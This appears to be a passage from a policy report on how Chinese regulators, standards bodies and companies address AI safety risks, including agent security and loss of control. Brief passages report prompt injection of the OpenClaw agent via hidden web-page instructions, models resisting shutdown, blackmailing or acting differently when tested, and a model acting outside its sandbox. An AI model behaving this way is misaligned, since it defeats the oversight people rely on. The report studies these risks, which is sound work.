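The standards come closest to addressing loss of control in the work on agents, which sped up because of concern about OpenClaw. This AI agent, which users install themselves, spread quickly in China in early 2026, and by March several agencies had warned about it. AI Safety in China lists the problems that CNCERT/CC raised: hidden instructions in web pages that trick the agent into leaking data, misread requests, malicious plug-ins and known software flaws. TC260 responded with a draft practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw and on choosing a cloud environment for it.

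TC260 then set out a broader plan in a 90-page report on agent safety, which arranged risks under four abilities of an agent: perception, planning, memory and action. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. A general security framework for agents comes first. Others cover testing, connections between agents, groups of agents working together and the classification of agent applications.

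Most of the 11 threats are operational, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that cascade from one system to another. Two of the measures TC260 wants go further: limits on an agent's scope of behaviour and autonomy, and mechanisms for people to intervene in a running system. The newsletter cautiously reads these as a sign of "some concern about loss of human control", which seems right. A stop mechanism is useful against both confused and deceptive agents, but requiring one wouldn't show whether a capable agent would try to get around it. TC260 described that behaviour in version 3.0 a few months later.

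The 2026 priorities don't include tests for dangerous capabilities either. Besides grading and agents, they cover the maturity of companies' security, human-like chatbots, safety guardrails, and data and personal information. Zhou Bowen asked WG9 at its first meeting, on 31 March, to anticipate frontier risks, but TC260 published the priorities four days later, so they probably reflect plans made before the group was formed.

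### The older list of 31 risks

The requirements that most affect companies with public chatbots come from TC260-003, the basic security requirements for generative AI services, rather than from the framework. TC260 published them at the end of February 2024, half a year before version 1.0 of the framework. Providers use them in the security assessments that the CAC's rules require, and they later became the national standard GB/T 45654-2025.

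These requirements are more specific than the framework. Under TC260-003, a company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from its test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a separate set of questions that the model should refuse. The tests cover the 31 risks, starting with political content and discrimination.

Loss of control and weapons appeared in TC260-003, in a general clause near the beginning. TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The clause set no test or threshold and required no report, so a provider could meet every measurable requirement without checking for any of these abilities. But TC260 was using this vocabulary before the framework existed, in a document that companies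 had to study if they wanted to launch a chatbot.

The gap between the framework's list and companies' duties has not closed since. In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI that promises state support for research, better ethics rules and stronger risk monitoring. AI Safety in China notes that the article creates no new binding obligations for developers. CAICT has added loss of control and dangerous misuse to its own safety benchmark, but the benchmark is not part of TC260's standards. After the release of 3.0, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre, one of the bodies that compiled it, told CCTV News where compliance testing needed more work. He named poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and regular professional testing of guardrails, but did not mention tests for escape from human control.

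Part of the reason is that an inspector can check whether an image has a label far more easily than whether a model is hiding its abilities. But the CAC can move quickly on a new kind of risk when it wants to. Version 2.0 listed emotional dependence on human-like chatbots among the derivative risks in September 2025. By April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies had issued a binding regulation on such services, which took effect in July and bans virtual partners for minors. The December draft had required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The final text requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contacting a guardian or emergency contact. One derivative risk was therefore covered by binding rules within a year, in a form that companies could manage more easily, but loss of control, which is in the same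 class, was not.

### Did companies adopt the words or supply them?

Whether a drafting company such as Huawei is more likely to have borrowed a term or supplied it varies from term to term.

The framework's terms for agent risks plausibly came from companies, since those that run agents see stolen credentials and poisoned tools before a standards committee does. Ant Group worked with Tsinghua University on a security framework for OpenClaw covering five layers of an agent's life cycle, and Ant, Huawei and China Telecom had been writing about agents' "behavioural loss of control" since 2025. Version 3.0 also resembles TC260's earlier report on agents in that it lists planning, memory and tool use separately among its agent risks. The standards work seems to have contributed to this part of the framework, so a company's use of the same terms is poor evidence that it took them from there.

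The risks of escape from human control and weapons misuse more likely came from the state than from companies. TC260 wrote about self-replicating AI and biological weapons in TC260-003 in February 2024, and both subjects were in version 1.0 of the framework, the version with the least evidence of company involvement. Company engineers may have suggested the clause in TC260-003, but TC260 had already published these risks for the whole industry by the time it thanked Alibaba and Huawei in 2025. A company that mentions them now need not have helped draft either document.

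The three-way division and the grading factors are harder to interpret, because TC260 introduced them in the version whose acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. Those two companies' use of the scheme shows familiarity and perhaps some pride of authorship. If a company outside the drafting circle, such as Moonshot AI, used the same terms, that would be better evidence that the company had read the framework and chosen to follow it.

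A company can be acknowledged in a text or listed among its drafting units without accepting every risk the text names. TC260's lists don't record who wrote which passage or who objected. A single guide had 22 organisations and some fifty people working on it, so a security engineer may have worked on and discussed only data leaks. Volcano Engine's name on a guide is weak evidence of what the researchers who train models at its parent, ByteDance, think about deception or self-replication.

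Companies also have reasons to take part besides agreeing with the content. They learn early what regulators are planning, and they can push for tests their products already pass and argue against costly requirements. Alibaba releases many open-weight models, and the measures for open models in version 2.0 were mild. There is no evidence that Alibaba softened them, but its name in the acknowledgements doesn't show whether it pushed for stronger wording, weaker wording or neither.

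A signed article is better evidence of what a person believes than a place on a drafting list, because signing it means endorsing a specific argument. Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science*, which AI Safety in China summarised. They and their co-authors acknowledged possible "extreme risks" from the misuse of open-source models, suggested more caution with frontier models and urged Chinese developers to be more transparent about their safety measures. The article doesn't commit Alibaba or DeepSeek to these views.

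Membership in WG9 is weak evidence that a company approves of the framework. Concordia AI joined the group in 2026 even though it had criticised version 1.0.

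## The industry alliance's safety commitments of 2024 and 2025

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) on 24 December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) launched the commitments. The alliance works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and CAICT, the ministry's think tank, runs its secretariat.

The China AI Industry Alliance published its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) three and a half months after TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework, which asked industry associations to draw up conventions of self-regulation. The commitments may not be a response to that request, since they do not mention the framework, TC260 or the CAC, and the alliance had its own tradition of pledges. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) traces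 that tradition to 2019 and 2020, when working groups led by CAICT officials wrote a joint pledge that became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### The 17 signatories

| Kind of company | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Large technology groups | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through Volcano Engine), Huawei, Tencent |
| Model start-ups | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai), 01.AI |
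| Older AI companies | Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime |
| State telecoms operators | China Mobile, China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary) |
| Cybersecurity | 360 |

The English list uses registered names, some of them translated literally. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest AI" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything", so a search for "DeepSeek" in the document finds nothing.

Moonshot AI is the most notable company that did not sign the commitments. Singer names it beside DeepSeek as a maker of reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1 at the time. Six technology companies helped TC260 draft its January 2026 guide on the safe use of AI. Four of them (Alibaba, Ant, Huawei and Volcano Engine) signed the commitments, while Kuaishou and Xiaomi did not. These four therefore work with both TC260, the CAC's standards committee, and MIIT's alliance.

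### What the six clauses cover

| Clause | Main promises | Nearest match in version 1.0 | Nearest match in the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A named leader, a safety team, risk baselines, safeguards for open-source releases | Flaws passed on when developers reuse a model | Internal safety structures |
| Testing | Red-teaming before a release or update | Unreliable output; faulty systems | Red-teaming for severe threats |
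| Data | Detection of poisoned data, encryption, access controls | Poisoned training data; leaks | None close |
| Infrastructure | Monitoring, penetration tests, incident response | Backdoors; insecure computing infrastructure | Security of model weights, in part |
| Transparency | Public information on abilities, limits and risks | Poor explainability, loosely | Public reporting on abilities and limits |
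| Frontier research | Risk assessment of agents and robots; AI for good | Discrimination; uncontrollable AI, loosely | Research on risks; AI for global challenges |

The testing clause best shows which dangers the drafters had in mind. Companies promise to have specialists attack a model before they release it. For large models, they are to prioritize understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A developer could do all of this thoroughly without checking whether the model helps with a cyberattack or a pathogen. The typical failure covered by the clause would be a model that gives a patient bad advice, which is close to version 1.0's entry on faulty systems.

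Most of the framework risks that the commitments address are technical ones from version 1.0's inherent class. The commitments omit weapons, AI-assisted cyberattack and the whole cognition group. They also omit harmful content, which is more surprising because it dominates China's binding rules on AI. Perhaps the alliance saw no need to repeat what the CAC already enforces. The only outputs that companies promise to prevent are those that leak data.

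The clause on frontier research comes closest to addressing loss of control. It commits companies to assessing new applications, such as agents and robots, for "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements". "Frontier" describes new kinds of product in this clause, whereas foreign safety policies use it for the most capable models. The clause does not limit "uncontrollable elements" to systems that escape human control, and listing the phrase alongside bias and discrimination suggests that it refers to ordinary defects, such as a robot arm that jams.

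Zhang and colleagues say the signatories promised "alignment checks" throughout a model's life. That phrase is not in the alliance's English text or in the Chinese wording of the testing clause that CAICT published in 2025, so it shouldn't count as a promise about misaligned models.

The preamble's reference to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" closely follows a passage in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, not a TC260 document. CAICT cites the same passage in its risk report of December 2024. The commitments do not cite TC260's framework or use any of its distinctive phrases, so their overlap with it is only general.

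### The Seoul commitments without the thresholds

Singer argues that the foreign pledge made in Seoul in May 2024 directly inspired the Chinese text, and the close parallels make this believable. Both cover red-teaming, internal safety structures, transparency and research, sometimes in identical language. The Chinese text has more on data and infrastructure, and includes a line on open-source releases, an area where Chinese companies are especially competitive.

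The Seoul and Chinese commitments differ most in what happens when a model becomes dangerous. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul also promised to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Britain's technology secretary as saying that they committed not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". Signatories of the Chinese commitments promise only to set "realistic" risk baselines. The Chinese wording is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs", and each company decides what its needs are. A baseline sets a minimum for an ordinary product, but doesn't specify when a developer must stop.

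CAICT knew that the commitments left out risk thresholds. In its risk report of the same month, it described the Seoul companies' promise to set "risk thresholds" and to pause development and deployment when the risk is too great. When it asked signatories early in 2025 how they were carrying out the Chinese commitments, it pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Both policies rely on thresholds. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. That is a guess, but it fits with China's first detailed red lines coming from a nonprofit, Shanghai AI Laboratory, seven months later.

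Chinese companies could also sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The organisers approached several Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by early 2025.

### July 2025: misuse comes in, loss of control goes out

CAICT presented a revised text of the commitments on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state think tank CCID. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, hosted the presentation. The network had no dedicated staff or budget at the time, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), and CAICT kept the lead on the commitments.

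The new text is CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Despite its title, it has no formal link to TC260's framework and doesn't cite it. The wording in the English title changed from "safety" in the 2024 version to "security and safety", although the Chinese word is 安全 in both.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the first five clauses stayed the same. In the heavily revised clause on frontier research, companies now promise to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. This was the first time the commitments covered misuse, one of the framework's main concerns. Concordia AI points out that the drafters did not specify the fields or scenarios and that they removed the references to agents and embodied AI.

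The drafters cut the words "uncontrollable elements" along with those references. This removed the commitments' only allusion to control seven weeks before TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of version 2.0. The drafters may have been tidying a clumsy list, but cutting the phrase would be odd if they had been following TC260's thinking closely.

At the same session, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The commitments he was launching are less specific and do not require signatories to test for any of these risks.

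The revised text also has a seventh clause, on international cooperation. Companies promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and to share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They also promise public education and skills training to help close the "intelligence divide". Version 1.0 lists that divide as a risk, but the term was common in Chinese diplomacy, so its use here is weak evidence that the drafters took it from Version 1.0.

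### Did DeepSeek decline to sign again?

AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments, which added misuse to the text. The record doesn't establish that DeepSeek refused to renew its promises, though a refusal at that point would be important evidence about the company.

Five companies joined around the time of the conference: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Zhang and colleagues write that the five signed the updated commitments, while Concordia AI, which looked at the website that CAICT and the AIIA had set up, describes them as joining the original 17. In January 2026 CAICT counted 22 signatories of the December 2024 text in its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a total that matches the original 17 plus these five. CAICT's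 account deserves the most weight because it keeps the list.

On that count, the newcomers signed the old six-clause text, and DeepSeek's 2024 signature still stood. The seven-clause text was issued in the name of CnAISDA's members, which are research institutions, and CAICT's announcement of it lists no company signatures. DeepSeek did not sign again, but there is no good evidence that Alibaba, Huawei or any other original signatory did either. Only a published list of signatories to the seven-clause text would show whether DeepSeek was an exception.

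None of the five newcomers is a leading developer of large models. The commitments' clauses on data protection and incident response fit the work of a phone maker, while thresholds for weapons knowledge would have little relevance to it.

### What the signatories disclosed

CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for evaluation. In July it published the results on the commitments website, listing 43 practices from 18 companies under the six clauses. The practices cover team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI found the summaries generic, with little detail about what any one company does. At least four of the 22 signatories did not take part in that round.

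The examples in CAICT's January 2026 report give some idea of the areas in which Chinese companies had safety work to show. China Mobile issued internal guidance on risks in infrastructure and services. Alibaba set out compliance points for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. Tencent built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI component for vulnerabilities. But CAICT's example of how a company should decide which frontier risks to accept is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has four risk levels for cyberattack, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. CAICT would have had good reason to use a comparable framework from a Chinese signatory if one had been published.

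CAICT also accepts that disclosure alone isn't enough. It proposes sandbox trials and testing with third parties, partly to make sure what companies disclose is true.

The record on the Seoul commitments was worse. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them and that compliance elsewhere was also patchy. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has since moved toward fulfilling them. According to Concordia AI, it had staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model by September 2026. The Seoul commitments were meant to produce this kind of decision, although signatories also promised to publish their thresholds beforehand.

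Companies have kept signing narrower commitments. Thirteen companies signed the AIIA's commitments on agent safety in early February 2026. In July, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other internet companies signed a China Internet Association pact on how agents collect and use personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

### Why CAICT ranks loss of control below data leaks

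On 24 November 2025, CAICT published a 58-page safety report that ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the report.

| Priority | Example | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High | No specific example | Severe and likely; already present in current systems |
| Medium | Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, and the technology is mature |
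| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very severe, but unlikely soon, and the technology is immature |
| Low | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage | Limited reach so far |

CAICT adds that loss of control calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Putting current risks first makes sense, since a company with one safety team should probably fix the problems it already has. But the formula counts the technology's immaturity twice, once in the maturity score and again in the likelihood score, which is low largely for the same reason. As a result, any danger from a technology that doesn't exist yet will rank below familiar minor problems, however severe it would be.

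The ranking also rests on the assumption that loss of control will arrive with artificial general intelligence. Two months later, in the January 2026 report, CAICT described related behaviour in models already on the market. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs of a scenario in which it faced shutdown. Other models behaved better when they could tell they were being tested. All the models CAICT names in this passage are American. The January report has no ranking comparable to November's, but these examples make "low near-term likelihood" harder to defend, at least for early forms of loss of control.

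Chemical, biological and nuclear risks received less attention than loss of control. Concordia AI was surprised that the November report didn't mention them, given Yu's warning in July. In January, CAICT cited biological and chemical weapons as an example of an event whose probability users can hardly calculate. This is a fair point, but it makes such events hard to place in a ranking that needs a probability.

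Cyberattack received far more attention, probably because CAICT could measure it. Along with the November report, CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which had all signed the commitments. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm unchanged. The models refused less than 40 percent of the time under advanced prompt attacks. The companies had promised to red-team their models before release, and the results suggest that either the red-teaming or the fixes fell short on cyber misuse.

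### Benchmark 2.0: categories ahead of results

CAICT added frontier risks to its testing programme on 10 February 2026, when it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark. The original 2024 benchmark covered content, resistance to attack, and applications. Version 2.0 adds tests for agents, for particular sectors such as energy and finance, and for four frontier risks: self-awareness, deception, loss of control, and misuse in dangerous domains.

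This is the closest the MIIT side has come to addressing the framework's extreme risks in a way that could affect a company, though listing a category may not lead to published results. AI Safety in China notes that the results CAICT published during 2025 covered only hallucinations and coding models, fewer areas than the 2024 benchmark was meant to include. The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

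CAICT has also usually published its results without naming the models, so a company that did badly on deception would face little public pressure, and outsiders couldn't compare its results with its promises.

### Two vocabularies, one set of companies

The framework comes from the CAC's side of the government, and the commitments come from MIIT's. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names at least six other bodies involved, including the foreign ministry and the army. MIIT set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024, with a working group on safety and governance. The committee released its draft plan for safety standards in March 2025, two months after TC260 released one. MIIT officials also attend the alliance's meetings. A former vice minister attended the alliance's February 2026 plenary as chair of its strategic committee, according to SESEC's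 *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026).

CAICT's choice of citations shows signs of rivalry. Its January 2026 survey of Chinese policy includes the CAC's draft rules on human-like chatbots, the CAC's enforcement campaigns and MIIT's guide to safety standards, but omits version 2.0 of the framework, released four months earlier. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight in a report on AI safety governance in China.

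CAICT and TC260 also sort risks differently. CAICT divided AI safety into inherent (内生) and derivative (衍生) problems in December 2024, nine months before TC260 added a derivative class to the framework. CAICT uses "derivative" for everything that arises from use, including weapons, while TC260 puts weapons under application risks and keeps "derivative" for wider effects on society. A company that wrote only of "inherent and derivative" risks in 2025 could have taken the terms from CAICT, so they were weak evidence of the framework's influence even before Xi used them in July 2026.

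The ranking methods of TC260 and CAICT conflict more seriously. TC260's grading scheme gives more capable models higher scores, while CAICT's three factors rank the dangers of very capable future models lower.

In November 2025, while CAICT was ranking loss of control as medium to low, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report on risks that "could threaten human survival and development". The report also covered weapons misuse, including missiles, as TC260's list does. Concordia AI cautions that the report's language came from experts rather than political leaders. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) likewise found that Chinese regulators were still mainly concerned with content and information security. By September 2026, however, the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, according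 to Concordia AI's newsletter.

CAICT and TC260 have begun to describe deceptive models in similar terms. CAICT listed shutdown refusal and deception among the inherent problems of current models in January 2026, and TC260 did the same in version 3.0 of the framework eight months later. Both may have been reacting to the same foreign experiments, but they are also linked through people and companies. CAICT's Wei Kai is a vice-chair of WG9, TC260's AI safety group. CAICT thanked Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu for their help with the January report, and TC260 had thanked Alibaba for its help with version 2.0.

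The remaining difference would matter most to companies in the grading standard that TC260 is preparing. If the drafters follow CAICT in rating risks lower when the event is unlikely or the technology is immature, a developer's most capable model could receive a lower risk grade than a customer-service chatbot that leaks data.

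## White papers and speeches of Alibaba, Huawei, Ant Group and other large companies

Alibaba discussed loss of control and misuse in a joint paper with Tsinghua University before TC260 published the framework. This makes it easier to compare Alibaba's statements before and after the framework than those of the other companies. Alibaba's later statements vary a good deal with the audience. Its policy researchers discuss severe risks with scholars and journalists, while its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described a path to superintelligence to developers and investors without mentioning anything that could go wrong.

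### Alibaba's draft with Tsinghua, mid-2024

*全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, roughly "Global AI governance and the Chinese approach", is an undated consultation draft by Gu Dengchen and Liu Ming of Alibaba and two researchers from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. They almost certainly finished it in July or August 2024, shortly before TC260 released version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The latest event it mentions is a United Nations resolution of July 2024, and it describes a report from the UN's AI advisory body as due "this September". Its long review of China's AI plans, regulations and standards does not list the framework.

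Gu, Liu and colleagues call the prevention of loss of control and misuse the "most central" international issue in frontier AI. They define loss of control (失控) as a risk that comes from technical defects in developing, designing, deploying or using AI. They worry most that people will connect large models to cars and robots before anyone fully understands the models or can direct them at all times. The resulting harm could be hard to foresee or trace, and could be catastrophic.

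This definition falls between the two senses of 失控, ordinary malfunction and escape from human control. A defect that makes a robot dangerous is closer to malfunction than to the power-seeking AI that TC260 described a few weeks later. But the paper also raises the concern that people may not be able to direct a system at all times, which is part of the second sense.

The draft's discussion of misuse is mainly about armed forces, terrorists and extremist groups. It leaves the problem to governments, which it says must reach a consensus and cooperate, and it names no particular type of weapon. Its recommendations add cyberattacks and disinformation, and call for international channels for risk communication and emergencies.

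They also mention that some leading experts want red lines for AI, including one against deceiving people. They respond that science has to advance before anyone can decide what such lines should cover or how to enforce them. They cite the 2024 *Science* article on extreme AI risks by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and others, and discuss the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The article and the summits are the more likely sources of Alibaba's early vocabulary.

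The draft even has a rough version of the framework's first classification. A table of open questions separates risks of the AI system itself from risks that the system enables, which is close to the inherent and application risks of version 1.0. According to the draft, the table summarises what experts said at academic meetings, some of which were closed. TC260's drafters may have heard the same discussions. If Alibaba wrote about those two classes after 2024, that alone would not show that it was following TC260.

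The paper uses the risks partly to argue for restraint in regulation. It warns that people may mistake possible risks for present ones and so regulate too much or too early. It argues that governments should listen to industry because only developers and users on the front line can directly perceive the risks of a new technology. It ends by claiming that "not developing" is the greatest insecurity and the greatest risk. A box in the middle of the paper promotes Alibaba's Qwen models.

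Alibaba's working categories were much narrower than its account of the dangers. Gu, Liu and colleagues describe four areas in which Chinese and foreign companies had built safety tools:

- compliance with rules on personal information
- content safety
- model security
- protection of intellectual property

CAICT still used the same four to describe Alibaba's practices in its January 2026 report, after TC260 had published two versions of its framework. CAICT may have been summarising an older document, but the match suggests that the framework had not yet changed how Alibaba organised its safety work, at least as Alibaba presented it publicly.

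### Eddie Wu's speech on superintelligence, September 2025

Wu gave a speech titled "The Path Toward ASI" at Alibaba Cloud's annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, nine days after the CAC released version 2.0 of the Framework. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has the full speech in English. ASI means artificial superintelligence, a system that surpasses human intelligence and keeps improving itself. Wu said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), with abilities like a human's, now "appears inevitable" and is only a beginning.

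He described three stages. In the first, models learn from human text. In the second, which he thought AI had reached, they act for people by using software tools and writing code. In the third, they learn directly from raw data about the physical world, build their own training infrastructure and improve their own architecture. Once models cross that "singularity", he said, humanity will "press the 'accelerator'".

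The speech has no passage on safety, misuse, regulation or human control. Wu mentioned privacy once, as a weakness of the current way of connecting to models over the internet, and bias once, as something that future models will correct in themselves. He did ask how people would live with an intelligence greater than their own. He answered, "We are optimistic about the future," and then described programmers who give an instruction in the evening and have a working system the next day.

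In version 2.0, TC260 had written that a similar leap in intelligence could start a struggle for control. Wu's third stage includes the leap and the self-improvement but not the struggle. He mentioned goals set by humans in describing the second stage, but did not say who would set them in the third.

Wu's account of open models differs from TC260's in the same way. Version 2.0 warned that a defect in a base model spreads to everything built on it. Wu told his audience that developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 600 million times and made more than 170,000 derivative models from them. He wanted Qwen to become the "Android" of the AI era.

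The timing exaggerates the contrast. Wu may have finished the speech before the CAC released version 2.0, and developer keynotes don't usually discuss standards documents. But the warning had been in the framework since version 1.0, and some people at Alibaba certainly knew the text, since the company had helped with the revision. The speech is fairly good evidence that the framework's extreme risks had not affected how Alibaba's leadership presented its strategy, though it doesn't show what Wu believes.

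When the newsletter ChinaTalk republished a column on the speech, its editor thought that Wu seemed sincere but that investors' appetite for AI probably explained more of the tone. He pointed to the rise in Alibaba's share price and the company's plan to spend about 50 billion dollars on AI infrastructure over three years.

In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, Afra traces the caution of large Chinese companies to 2020, when Alibaba's founder Jack Ma criticised China's regulators and the authorities stopped the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. After that, companies talked about compliance and stability. She calls Wu's speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had "seriously evangelized" superintelligence.

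If Afra is right, a company that had spent five years presenting itself as responsible adopted American talk of AGI and the singularity without the warnings that many American developers attach to it. She also notes that China has no public figure like Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer known for arguing that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Wu was under less pressure to answer that argument than an American chief executive would have been.

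Wu presented the same three stages at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPOST. His version of the future was evidently acceptable at a conference run by the CAC, weeks after version 2.0 of the Framework had made preventing loss of control a principle.

### A model leaves its sandbox

Alibaba's governance staff continued to discuss frontier risks. Fu Hongyu, who heads the AI governance centre at Alibaba's research institute and co-wrote the 2025 *Science* article on open models, spoke to reporters in Chengdu on 25 July 2026 during a series of APEC events. 每经网's *阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇* (2026), a report on the National Business Daily website, records his comments on an OpenAI model that had started looking for vulnerabilities on its own during a test.

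Fu agreed that the model had acted autonomously outside its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test software, but he took the lesson to be about cyber defence. He said the incident showed that attackers and defenders face unequal risks, so the priority should be to use AI to harden infrastructure. He thought Chinese open-source models were well suited to that job. In the newspaper's account, he did not say what developers should do to keep a model inside its sandbox.

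Fu's answer is incomplete but reasonable, since better defences would help whether a human or a model carried out the attack. He also uses an example of loss of control to argue for Alibaba's own products. Two months later, in version 3.0 of the Framework, TC260 treated such incidents as a cyberattack risk, as Fu did, but also as a defect in the technology itself.

Fu also compared AI governance to fastening the seat belt in a speeding car, and asked for a built-in safety architecture covering the "full life cycle" from data and training to deployment. His word for "built-in", 内生, also appears in TC260's "inherent risks" (内生风险), but the overlap is a coincidence. 内生安全 is a cybersecurity phrase for security built into a system instead of added later, so a search for 内生 in company documents would wrongly count Fu's remark as a borrowing.

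A company's use of "full life cycle" isn't evidence that it took up the Framework's terms either. According to Gu, Liu and colleagues, Alibaba used the phrase in a 2023 white paper on governing generative AI, a year before version 1.0 of the Framework.

### Self-improvement as a selling point, September 2026

Alibaba announced progress in recursive self-improvement at the 2026 Apsara Conference, eight days after TC260 raised it as a concern in the preface to version 3.0 of the Framework.

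According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), which reproduces the company's press release, Alibaba let its Qwen3.8-Max model run a fully automated research process for a month. Over 33 cycles, the model designed training pipelines, checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors. The updated model scored 45 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, up from 40. Alibaba credits the gain to both the automated work and post-training techniques, so the self-improvement alone may account for less than five points.

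李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, describes recursive self-improvement as Wu's chosen route to superintelligence and says that humans had "zero participation" in the 33 cycles. Alibaba advertised the absence of people as a technical achievement, while TC260 treats it as a reason to worry about control and asks that people keep the final decision at critical stages. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a month of supervised experiments with one model need not include any critical stage, but neither the press release nor 李's article explains how Alibaba decided which stages were critical.

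李 also reports that the model, given one real specification for part of a chip, worked by itself for more than 60 hours, called design software over 10,000 times and reduced the area of the design by 42 percent. Working alone for that long makes the framework's agent risks, such as plans that drift from what the user wanted, matter in practice.

Li's account also uses the word "alignment" (对齐). Wu wanted AI to understand sounds, images and expressions and to align with human culture, taste and values. This is an argument for models that handle speech and video, and it differs from what safety researchers mean by alignment.

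Wu's main claim was that machines will one day do 1,000 times as much thinking as humans, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). Alibaba also announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Alibaba Unveils New Powerful Chip And Ambitious AI Model Plans* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported these plans alongside calls from American AI leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to slow development overall. Those leaders also describe Chinese AI as a threat to the United States, which would give a Chinese executive little reason to repeat their calls.

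### Huawei and Ant Group: agents that go off course

Huawei and Ant Group have written the most about the risks of agents. In their joint white paper of September 2025, "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控) means that an agent departs from its planned behaviour. This can happen while the user is still able to stop the agent, so the phrase describes a fault that might lead to the more severe loss of control meant in the framework.

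Ant Group's most specific contribution is the five-layer security framework for OpenClaw that it published with Tsinghua in early 2026. AI Safety in China lists the framework among the technical responses to concerns about OpenClaw's security. It also lists a security audit tool from the Beijing AI Safety Institute and reports that CAICT and two universities disclosed and fixed a vulnerability.

Ant's stated concern is the security of deployed agents, a natural priority for a payments company. An agent with access to a wallet can do damage without seeking power, for example if a malicious web page redirects a single transfer. TC260's draft guide on OpenClaw is also arranged by life cycle, but the two organisations were reacting to the same product in the same months, so neither needed to copy the other.

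Version 3.0 came out about half a year later, so it can't be Ant's source. These joint documents don't show whether Huawei or Ant cites the framework in its own papers.

### 360, Tencent, Baidu and the market for safety

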